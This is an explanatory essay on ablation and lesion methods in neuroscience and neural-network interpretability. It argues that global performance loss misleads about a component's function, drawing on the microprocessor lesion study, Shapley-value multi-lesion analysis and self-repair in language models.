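# Why overall performance loss can mislead about what a network component does

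## What does a lesion study measure, and what does it leave out?

In a lesion study, a researcher disables one part of a working system and records what the system then does worse. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments in their patients to damage at specific places in the brain. Later, a patient known as H.M. had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue in the medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. The psychologist Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes the reasoning common to such cases, in which the researcher observes a dysfunction and infers a function from it.

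Computer scientists borrowed the method and usually call it ablation. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces the technical use of the word to Newell, who proposed removing individual parts of a complex system to see how its performance changed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, equates ablation in computer science with lesioning in neuroscience.

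A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives over weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task reasonably well, but nobody assigns jobs to the units, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. A component is any part that a researcher can remove separately, whether a unit, a connection, a layer, or a group of these. The number of components therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, the components were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The models had between 234 and 1,188 of these components. When they treated the neurons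 inside the MLP blocks as components, the count was between 229,376 and 350,208.

Switching a component off usually means overwriting its output with zeros or some other stand-in value while the rest of the network runs as before.

### Computing the loss

The researcher needs a test set, which is a collection of inputs with known answers that the network did not see in training. The intact network processes every input and receives a score. Then the researcher disables component *c*, runs the same inputs again, and subtracts. The global performance loss is the average difference over the *n* inputs:

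$$L(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,s_{\text{without }c}(x_i) - s_{\text{intact}}(x_i)\,\big]$$

A positive *L* means damage if *s* counts errors. If *s* counts correct answers, damage makes *L* negative, and many researchers then reverse the subtraction.

An importance score is a single number used to rank components, most commonly based on global performance loss. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes a more elaborate method by Ghorbani and Zou that estimates each neuron's Shapley value. This value is the neuron's average contribution to performance over all the orders in which neurons could join the network. Two neurons that help only when both are present therefore share the credit, but each neuron still gets only one number.

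Even the plain version involves choices that a reader of the final figure may not notice. One is the baseline. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, define a "necessity score" as the share of performance that disappears with the lesion. Li and Subramani also report something called necessity, but they first deduct the damage done by removing a random set of components of the same size and type, on the grounds that any removal costs the network some capacity. Suppose accuracy is 80% intact, 50% after the lesion of interest, and 70% after the random one. The necessity is 37.5% by the survey's formula and 25% by Li and Subramani's. (The survey recommends the random comparison too, but as a separate test.)

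The result of a lesion study depends heavily on how performance is scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two language models of about 8 billion parameters and tested them on a large set of exam-style questions. When they scored the models by the probabilities assigned to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered performance substantially. The questions and lesions were the same in both cases, and a researcher who had used only the first scoring method would have judged most of the network removable.

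### Four claims that run together

Researchers who report a loss often go on to say that the component matters, and that phrase can cover four different claims.

The weakest claim drawn from a lesion study is that the component affects the score. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have been contributing causally. That is about right if "contributing" means only that the score on the test set used depends on the head producing its usual output.

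An average loss is poor evidence for the stronger claim that the network needs the component, meaning that it cannot get the right answer without it. A loss of 10 points could mean that ten more inputs in every hundred went wrong, or that fifteen went wrong and five that used to fail came right. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a related point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from observation through intervention to counterfactuals. A lesion averaged over many prompts is evidence about an intervention, whereas necessity is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened on one particular input. The gap looks narrower in a network than in a patient, since a researcher can run the identical input twice, with the component on and off. But rerunning does not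 show that the component is *the* mechanism, which would require ruling out other routes to the same behaviour, or that a network trained without the component would have failed. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses a suitably modest phrase for what lesions after training measure, "inference-time functional dependence".

Researchers usually test whether a component carries task information without lesioning it. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from the component's output. Barez and colleagues warn that information a probe can decode need not play any causal role in the network's prediction. Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which probes could read parts of speech from the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT predicted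 words almost as well as before. Conversely, a component that emits the same value for every input carries no information about the answer, but later components may rely on that value, so removing it could greatly lower the score.

The fourth claim is that the component performs a particular function. A component's function, or role, is what input it receives, how it transforms that input, and what the rest of the network uses the result for. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) sets a demanding standard for knowing this. We understand a part, by that standard, when we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it.

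Researchers often seem to slip from one of these claims to another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the causal ladder, so the figure describes wording, and they do not take it to mean that the findings are unreliable.

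### The inference from loss to function

Written out, the argument that leads from a loss to a function has four premises.

1. With component *c* switched off, the network scores worse on the test set.
2. The damage comes from the absence of what *c* supplied, and not from disturbing the network in general.
3. What *c* supplied matters to this task in particular.
4. The thing the network got worse at is the thing *c* computes.

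Only premise 1 is a direct observation. The rest need evidence that the loss figure does not contain.

The standard extra evidence for premise 2 is a comparison with a random lesion of the same size. If removing an arbitrary set of components does as much harm, the performance loss provides little information about *c*.

Testing premise 3 requires scoring lesions on other tasks. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each task, they used automatic methods to select the heads and blocks that mattered most across a thousand examples, set those to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 fresh examples. They also measured each task's accuracy after removing the components selected for the other tasks. Removing most of the selected sets hurt accuracy more than removing a matched random set. But a task lost on average only 0.7 percentage points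 more from the removal of its own components than from the removal of another task's. With a different selection method, the gap was 5.4 points. A researcher who had tested only one task could reasonably have concluded that the selected components were specific to it. The gaps were much larger for individual neurons, at 29.4 and 26.8 points, so task-specific lesions are possible in these models, but whole heads and blocks mostly seem too coarse to produce them.

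Premise 4 is the hardest to support, and more lesions alone will not support it. Genon and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "function". A "behavioural function" is a psychological category, such as episodic memory or speech production. An "operation-function" is the computation a region performs, which may contribute to many behaviours. A lesion study identifies behavioural functions. Researchers have linked the hippocampus, for example, to episodic memory, spatial navigation, novelty detection and imagining scenes, among many others. Genon and colleagues suspect that a common operation underlies these, but no single experiment shows it directly.

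*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with various kinds of hammer damage, selects the few that have trouble only with their display, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but this doesn't explain how the card turns data into a picture. To explain that, a researcher would have to record the card's inputs and outputs, work out a rule connecting them, and test the rule on new inputs.

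Researchers also infer that a component has no function when removing it causes no loss, which is at least as risky as inferring function from loss. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a paper on memory research, states that when a behaviour survives the loss of a brain area, the area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions and may still matter under others. The rest of the system may also compensate for the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled a layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated for it. According to Genon and colleagues, the discovery that different systems can produce the same behaviour led brain researchers to accept that some functions may have no necessary and sufficient area.

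### Three components

A hypothetical example shows how much a performance-loss figure can leave out about a lesion's effects. An image classifier has units that communicate by brief pulses, called spikes. Half of the test images are clean and half have noise added. The intact network misclassifies 10% of the clean images and 20% of the noisy ones. A researcher removes components A, B and C one at a time, restoring each before removing the next.

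| Network | Error on clean images | Error on noisy images | Average error | Global performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10% | 20% | 15% | – |
| Without A | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |
| Without B | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10 points |
| Without C | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0 points |

A and B have the same importance score, but the network's accuracy depends on A for every kind of image and on B only for noisy ones. Someone shrinking the network for use on clean images could remove B without losing accuracy, while removing A would lower it.

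Even with the same network and lesions, the tie also depends on the fraction *p* of test images that are noisy. Removing A lowers performance by 10 points whatever *p* is, while removing B lowers it by 20*p* points, so the losses are equal only at *p* = ½. If one image in ten is noisy, B's loss is 2 points and A looks five times as important. If nine in ten are noisy, B's loss is 18 points and B looks more important.

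Removing C causes no performance loss, so a researcher ranking components by importance would put it last. But removing it also increases the network's spike count from 1,000 to 1,400. C may suppress other units, or its absence may trigger extra activity that is harmless on these images but would not be on others. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that C affected the network's activity, which a researcher who recorded only errors would have missed.

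Li, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neuro-computing*, warn that naive lesion analysis "can be misleading if it only measures global performance loss". They propose scoring each lesion separately for energy use and robustness, and they tried this on a spiking network modelled on zebrafish wiring. Measuring only error, they argue, ignores how much energy the activity uses. Spike counts alone are no better, because a part can be sparse but irrelevant, or active but redundant. In the invented classifier, a spike count would pick out C, and a robustness measure would separate A from B if it compared clean images with noisy ones.

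Neither measure would show what A, B or C computes. B might filter out noise, or it might detect coarse shapes that stay legible under noise while other components use finer detail to handle clean images. The error rates would be the same in both cases. Jonas and Kording, whom Li and colleagues cite for their warning, had run into this problem even though they scored each behaviour of their system separately instead of averaging across tasks. They judged the effect of a lesion to be "only indirectly indicative" of a part's role.

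## What did lesions reveal about a microprocessor that is fully understood?

Researchers can rarely check a conclusion from a lesion study, because they seldom know beforehand what the damaged part does. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by lesioning a simulation of a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run commercial video games and had 3,510 transistors to lesion.

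A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make an adder, and adders form part of the unit that does the processor's arithmetic. The processor reads an instruction from memory, carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers, and then reads the next one. A game is a long list of such instructions, stored outside the processor.

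### Lesioning every transistor

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They had also tried Asteroids, but kept only the games that reliably produced a picture in the simulation. They then forced each transistor's input high, one at a time, so that the transistor stayed on permanently. They describe this as removing the transistor, though it remains in the circuit. They counted a game as working if the machine drew the game's first frame. Nobody played the games, since the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

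| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 5.7% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5.3% |

The counts add up to 3,511, one too many. Jonas and Kording don't explain this, and it makes no difference to their argument.

The test is coarse, since a game that drew one frame and then froze would have passed. So "no effect" means no effect on starting up, and some of the 1,565 transistors probably do work that the games need only later.

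### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call one of the 186 transistors in the last row a Donkey Kong transistor just because the machine can run Space Invaders and Pitfall without it, but not Donkey Kong. The transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, which any program may use. Jonas and Kording do not trace each of the 186 to its circuit, but an invented example shows how a general-purpose part can end up in that row.

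The processor adds two numbers with a row of one-bit adders, one for each binary place: ones, twos, fours, eights and so on. Each adder receives a bit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the place below. It produces a sum bit *s* and a carry *c′* for the place above:

$$s = a \oplus b \oplus c, \qquad c' = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least two of } a, b, c \text{ are } 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

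The symbol ⊕ means that *s* is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. If a jammed transistor holds the carry out of the eights place at 0, 3 + 4 still comes to 7, because it involves no carrying. But 12 + 12 comes to 8 instead of 24, because the carry, worth 16, is lost.

Suppose also that Donkey Kong's start-up code adds 12 and 12 to find its next instruction in memory. With the lesion, the processor jumps to the wrong place and the game never appears. The other two games happen not to carry out of the eights place before their first frame, so they start normally. A researcher who saw only these results would have found a part that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs.

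That would be true, but it would be a fact about the three programs. If a programmer rearranged Donkey Kong so that the sum became 3 + 4, no game would need the transistor to start. If instead Space Invaders also had to add 12 and 12, losing the transistor would stop two games. In both cases, the transistor's job would still be to carry a 16. This is why Jonas and Kording expect that such a finding would not generalise to other games.

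### Why separate scores were not enough

Li, Zhang and Zhou cite this study when they warn against relying on global performance loss. But Jonas and Kording had a separate result for each game, as a critic of averaging would recommend, and they still could not work out from those results what any transistor did.

Scoring the three games separately showed which ones failed when a transistor was removed. An average would have given the same value, a loss of one third, to all 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game. But separate scores still allow only eight patterns of success and failure for 3,510 transistors, so parts with quite different jobs must share a pattern. The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game presumably include parts of the circuits that read instructions, interpret them and store intermediate results.

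More games would produce more patterns. Knowing that a lesion stops 40 games out of 1,000 would be useful, but only if the researcher could also discover that those 40 programs all carry a 16 at some point. Splitting performance by task helps to identify a function to the extent that the tasks use different operations and somebody knows what those differences are.

Recording the transistors' activity did not establish what they do either. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they present was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the pattern reflected different stages of the game. They also used Granger causality, a statistical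 method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a stricter way of separating functions, called double dissociation. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, define it as a case where a lesion of region *a* disturbs function *A* but not *B*, and a lesion of region *b* disturbs *B* but not *A*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

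If a patient with a lesion can no longer do task X but can still do task Y, X may simply be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A second patient whose lesion has the reverse effect makes that explanation unlikely, because X can't be both more and less fragile than Y.

On the chip, however, a double dissociation requires only one transistor whose failure stops Donkey Kong alone and another whose failure stops Space Invaders alone. The jammed carry in the eights place would form such a pair with the same transistor in the sixty-fours place if jamming the second stopped only Space Invaders. But the two transistors do the same job in two copies of the same circuit, and neither is specialised for a game. The games also share 1,560 transistors that are indispensable to both. The double dissociation shows that the damage was specific to particular programs, but it does not show what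 the damaged parts compute.

The problem also arises in networks other than chips. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a network based on the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They then applied each kind of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to brain structures. Every kind, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in networks without clearly separable modules.

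Lesions can still be useful. In a second, simpler network, Young and colleagues recovered reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions, but only by combining the lesion effects with a formal definition of function and knowledge of the connections. They describe knowledge of the connections as necessary but insufficient. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater seems right to conclude that double dissociation is unreliable as an abstract principle, so researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

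Zavaglia and colleagues also describe lesions that improve performance. In the Sprague effect, damage to one side of the visual cortex impairs vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, partly restores it. The first lesion likely upset a balance between interacting regions, and the second partly corrected it. Inferring function directly from the lesions would instead suggest that the colliculus normally impairs vision. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly, researchers would need to test every combination of intact and damaged regions, including those with several lesions at once.

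### The radio arguments

The psychologist Richard Gregory makes a similar point about a radio in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the part was there to suppress howling. The radio without that part is a different machine, in which every other part works under changed conditions, and the howl is produced by that new machine. Gregory recalls first making this argument in a paper for an early cybernetics meeting at the National Physical Laboratory in Britain. His interest in the subject was an old one, since *Perceptual illusions and brain models* lists a 1961 chapter by him called "The brain as an engineering problem".

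Jonas and Kording were inspired by *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagines colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components by the methods they use on cells. They buy many identical working radios and remove components one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire connects a long extendable object to the rest of the radio, and the field names that object the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student finds that some radios play without it and need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue about which object matters more until somebody discovers a switch that determines which one the radio needs, and the switch is named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

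An engineer would presumably recognise two aerials and a switch for choosing between wavebands. Each camp's lesion result was correct for the setting its radios were in, but the camps were wrong to treat a part's importance as independent of that setting. Similarly, a transistor can be necessary for one game and irrelevant to another.

Lazebnik accepts that if one component has burnt out, comparing the broken radio with working ones may well reveal it, and replacing it will probably fix the set. The method fails when several adjustable components are slightly out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections show the fault. Lazebnik's main complaint, though, is about language. Biologists draw boxes and arrows, and more lesions would not give them a standard quantitative notation like the one engineers use to describe a circuit and calculate its behaviour.

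### When would lesions on the chip say more?

Jonas and Kording concede that their choice of behaviours was part of the problem. Starting a video game involves many operations at once. They write that the lesions might have been more meaningful if they could have made the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step.

Suppose a processor runs a program that repeatedly adds 12 and 12, which requires carrying in binary, and then an otherwise identical program that adds 3 and 4, which does not. Both programs depend on the circuits that read and interpret instructions, so lesions there should disrupt both. If a lesion disrupts only the first sum, the damaged part may belong to the adder's carrying circuit, and a few more well-chosen sums would narrow the candidates. The comparison is informative because the researcher knows exactly how the two programs differ.

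But to design it, the researcher must already suspect that the chip adds numbers and that adding involves carrying. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have looked for adders had they known the processor contained them. Lesions seem better suited to testing a proposed function than to discovering one. Jonas and Kording also say that in brains, it is extremely difficult or impossible to find a behaviour that requires only one operation.

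Another reply is that researchers should lesion whole modules rather than single transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling the machine's entire graphics chip might reveal roughly which module does what, but not that this would amount to understanding, any more than finding the damaged video card did in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. Their own test, which checked whether a game still drew a frame, would not have revealed even the rough division of labour, because no game draws a frame without the graphics chip or without the processor's clock. To tell these failures apart, a researcher would also have to check whether the processor was still executing instructions.

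In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response published by a Stanford neuroscience institute, Benster agrees that lesioning a whole chip transistor by transistor would not explain how it works. Benster proposes controlling the inputs of small circuits and observing their outputs instead. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, do the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then move up to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might provide a description an engineer would accept.

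This is a good plan for a chip, and it comes close to Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding a part, but it is no longer a lesion study. It also requires the researcher to know where each module begins and ends, and Benster admits that nobody knows what the modules of the brain are, or whether it has that kind of hierarchy.

### How far does a chip resemble a trained network?

Benster also objects that a processor tends either to run or to crash, whereas brain lesions usually have graded effects. Benster cites a study by Vladimirov and colleagues, who recorded nearly all the neurons of larval zebrafish while the fish swam against a simulated current, then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. Destroying some groups weakened the fish's swimming. Destroying an area that researchers had thought important for swimming and posture made the fish swim more often. A graded measurement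 carries more information than a yes or no, but this last result is about as hard to interpret as the howling radio.

Jonas and Kording discuss several differences between the chip and a brain. The chip has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time, and a researcher can manipulate it in any way. This should make it easier to analyse, so they find it worrying that standard methods did so poorly.

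In one respect, though, the chip was an unusually unpromising place to look for specialised parts. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their instructions, which are stored outside the processor. Jonas and Kording lesioned only the general-purpose circuitry, which has no part specific to Donkey Kong. In a trained neural network, the same weights hold both what is general and what is specific to a task, so specialised components can exist there. Li and Subramani found task-specific effects when they lesioned neurons in language models, which is some evidence that such components do exist. Jonas and Kording also say that a large mammalian brain has far more specialisation than the processor.

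So the study shows that a component can look specialised merely because one of the tasks in the test happened to use it, not that apparent specialisation is always misleading. A researcher who finds such a pattern in a neural network has to rule out this explanation.

Redundancy is the other large difference. Jamming a single transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases, and the chip cannot reorganise itself around the damage. Brains can, and in some language models later layers partly compensate for a missing layer as soon as it is removed. In those systems, a lesion with no visible effect is therefore even weaker evidence that the damaged part is unimportant than it was on the chip.

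## What happens when other components can take over the lost work?

Suppose two components of a network, A and B, supply the same signal, and later steps need it from only one of them. If a researcher removes either one, the other still supplies the signal and the network still scores 100%. Removing both lowers the score to zero. A researcher who removes one component at a time would give both A and B importance scores of zero, although the network can't do the task without at least one of them.

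Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate, since the signal gets through if A or B is working. They attribute gaps in researchers' maps of circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular tasks, largely to OR gates. A common way to find a circuit is to delete connections from the intact network one by one and keep those whose deletion matters. In an OR gate, this search removes A because B still carries the signal, then keeps B because it has become necessary. Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately in the intact network miss both.

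Brain regions can also take over for one another. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which Mohler and Wurtz destroyed the superior colliculus in the midbrain and found that the animals could still detect visual targets. Destroying the primary visual cortex did impair detection, but the impairment faded over a month or two. Destroying both caused complete blindness in the part of the visual field where the lesions' effects overlapped. The colliculus had looked irrelevant to detection when the visual cortex was intact.

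### Averaging over combinations of lesions

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, treats A and B more sensibly. Written out, a component's average contribution over all the orders in which components could join the network is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[\,v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\,\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of components, *R* runs through all *n*! orders of the components, *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of components that come before *i* in *R*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's score when only the components in *S* are intact.

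A and B have only two possible orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, A adds nothing. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and B also gets one half. The two values add up to the full score of 1. An ordinary single lesion corresponds to looking only at the orders in which a component comes last, which is why it gives A and B nothing.

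### When a second lesion undoes the first

Lesions can also interact in the opposite way. In the Sprague effect, which J. M. Sprague described in cats in 1966, a second lesion partly restores vision that a first one impaired. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, the cats recovered some sight after Sprague removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the cortical lesion, or cut the fibres joining the two colliculi. Sprague proposed that the colliculus opposite the cortical lesion had been inhibiting the other one.

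Later work revised this. *Seeing without a Scene* describes an experiment with ibotenic acid, which inactivates neurons but spares nerve fibres passing through the area. Injecting it into the same colliculus did not produce the Sprague effect. The fibres that matter apparently start in the substantia nigra, a deeper structure, and cross through one colliculus to inhibit the other. Sprague's surgery had cut them along with everything else, so the loss of neurons in the colliculus was not the reason the second lesion restored vision.

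*A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports a similar cancellation in rodents. Inactivating a frontal area on one side biased the animals' visual choices, but inactivating it on both sides removed the bias. The study attributes the bias to an imbalance between the hemispheres rather than to the activity level of any one structure.

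A toy network with two components reproduces the pattern. Component D disrupts the output, and component K keeps D in check. The network scores 1 with both, 1 with K alone, 1 with neither, and 0 with D alone. Removing K is therefore fatal, and removing D as well restores the score. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

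Lesioning D alone would not change performance, so D would look neutral. Its Shapley value is negative because D harms performance when K is missing.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found almost exactly this pair in a real network. They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the wiring and weights of a network that played Space Invaders, one of the games Jonas and Kording had used. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons received a compressed version of the screen, and six represented the possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When they fed it noise instead of the game, it averaged 175.

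They first removed neurons one at a time. Most removals made little difference, but removing either of two input neurons did serious damage, and removing either of two others improved the score. When they cut connections one at a time, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did little damage.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then tested combinations of lesions. The 51 connections alone allow more than two quadrillion combinations, so they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. A connection into neuron 0 from an input neuron labelled −4 had a large negative value, even though cutting that connection alone had changed almost nothing.

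Recordings of the neurons' activity showed why. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". The input from neuron −4 (D) kept driving it, and its inhibitory self-connection (K), the most important connection in the network, held it down. Without K, neuron 0 overwhelmed the other outputs and the player froze. With both connections cut, nothing drove neuron 0 strongly enough to overwhelm the others, and the score recovered. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have dropped the harmful input, but instead added a connection to counteract it.

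This account explains why removing all of neuron 0 was harmless, because that lesion removes both the harmful input and the brake. It explains less well why neuron 0 as a whole ranks first. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the ranking to the self-connection, but their detailed analysis covers pairs of connections, not combinations of neurons.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also compared the single-lesion results with how much each lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations most, which would normally seem to confirm the single-lesion results. The Shapley values showed no such relationship with the correlation changes. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the agreement misleading. It could arise because both measures came from the same single lesions, and neither could detect an effect that requires two lesions.

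### From one score to many

In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) studied the networks controlling simulated agents. They gave each element a contribution value, choosing the values that best predicted performance after several lesions at once. The predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. In *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, Keinan and colleagues (2004) set out a method for calculating elements' contributions and interactions, and applied it to experiments on spatial attention in cats.

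In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues extended the method to outputs with many elements. If a network generates an image, *v*(*S*) can be the whole image, and the researcher does the subtraction and averaging separately for every pixel. Each component then gets a map of contributions with the same dimensions as the output, which Dixit and colleagues call a Shapley Mode.

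Dixit and colleagues studied a network that generates faces using 1,987 filters. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. The researchers grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another changed a smile with visible teeth into one with closed lips. The faces still looked realistic, so a single score for realism would probably have barely changed. When they removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, the network had no good substitute for the eyes and filled the area with a dark patch.

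The method also works on much larger networks. Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, eight in each of 32 layers. Dixit and colleagues calculated every expert's contribution to nine tasks, including arithmetic and identifying languages, which took almost nine days on one processor. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing all seven others in that layer made no significant difference. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy about as much as removing one of the highest-ranked.

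### Total effect, direct effect and self-repair

In the example at the start, B supplied its signal whether or not A was there. But in a language model, removing an earlier component can change what later components contribute. This can happen without any retraining, because the later components are computing on different inputs.

To measure the change, researchers calculate how much a single head's own output adds to the model's score, called a logit, for the correct next token (a word or part of a word). They can do this because every attention head and MLP block in these models adds its output to a running total, which a final step converts into a logit for each possible next token.

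McGrath and colleagues use this to separate two effects of altering a component *c*. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to react. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact network. Writing ℓ for the logit,

$$\text{TE}(c) = \ell(c \text{ altered, rest free}) - \ell(\text{intact})$$

$$\text{DE}(c) = \ell(c \text{ altered, rest held fixed}) - \ell(\text{intact})$$

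An ordinary lesion measures the total effect, so global performance loss is an average of total effects. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because a lesion should also deprive later components of useful input. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

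Two changes in later layers partly compensated for a disabled layer. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the model's preferred answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This backup appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Other researchers had suggested dropout as the cause of this kind of backup.

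Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

In one worked example, a head's direct effect adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Lesioning the head changes the direct effect by −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who saw only the drop of 0.2 would credit the head with less than half of its direct effect.

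Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, other components compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. The repair was seldom complete, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after the head was removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image model too, and finds that it depends on what the removed blocks had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

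Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair distorting an importance ranking when the aim is only to find the important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after losing part of their apparent effect. McGrath and colleagues are more worried, because they think that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, self-repair would reduce the highest scores most, and the ranking would be least reliable at the top.

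### Is anything really taking over?

Self-repair often occurs without another component taking over the lost work. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and this effect enlarges it by 2%, the logit rises by 0.3. That would account for essentially all the self-repair in the worked case, even if no other component had changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

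Self-repair can also occur when a later component was cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If the first is removed, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though nothing has replaced the first component. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behaved this way.

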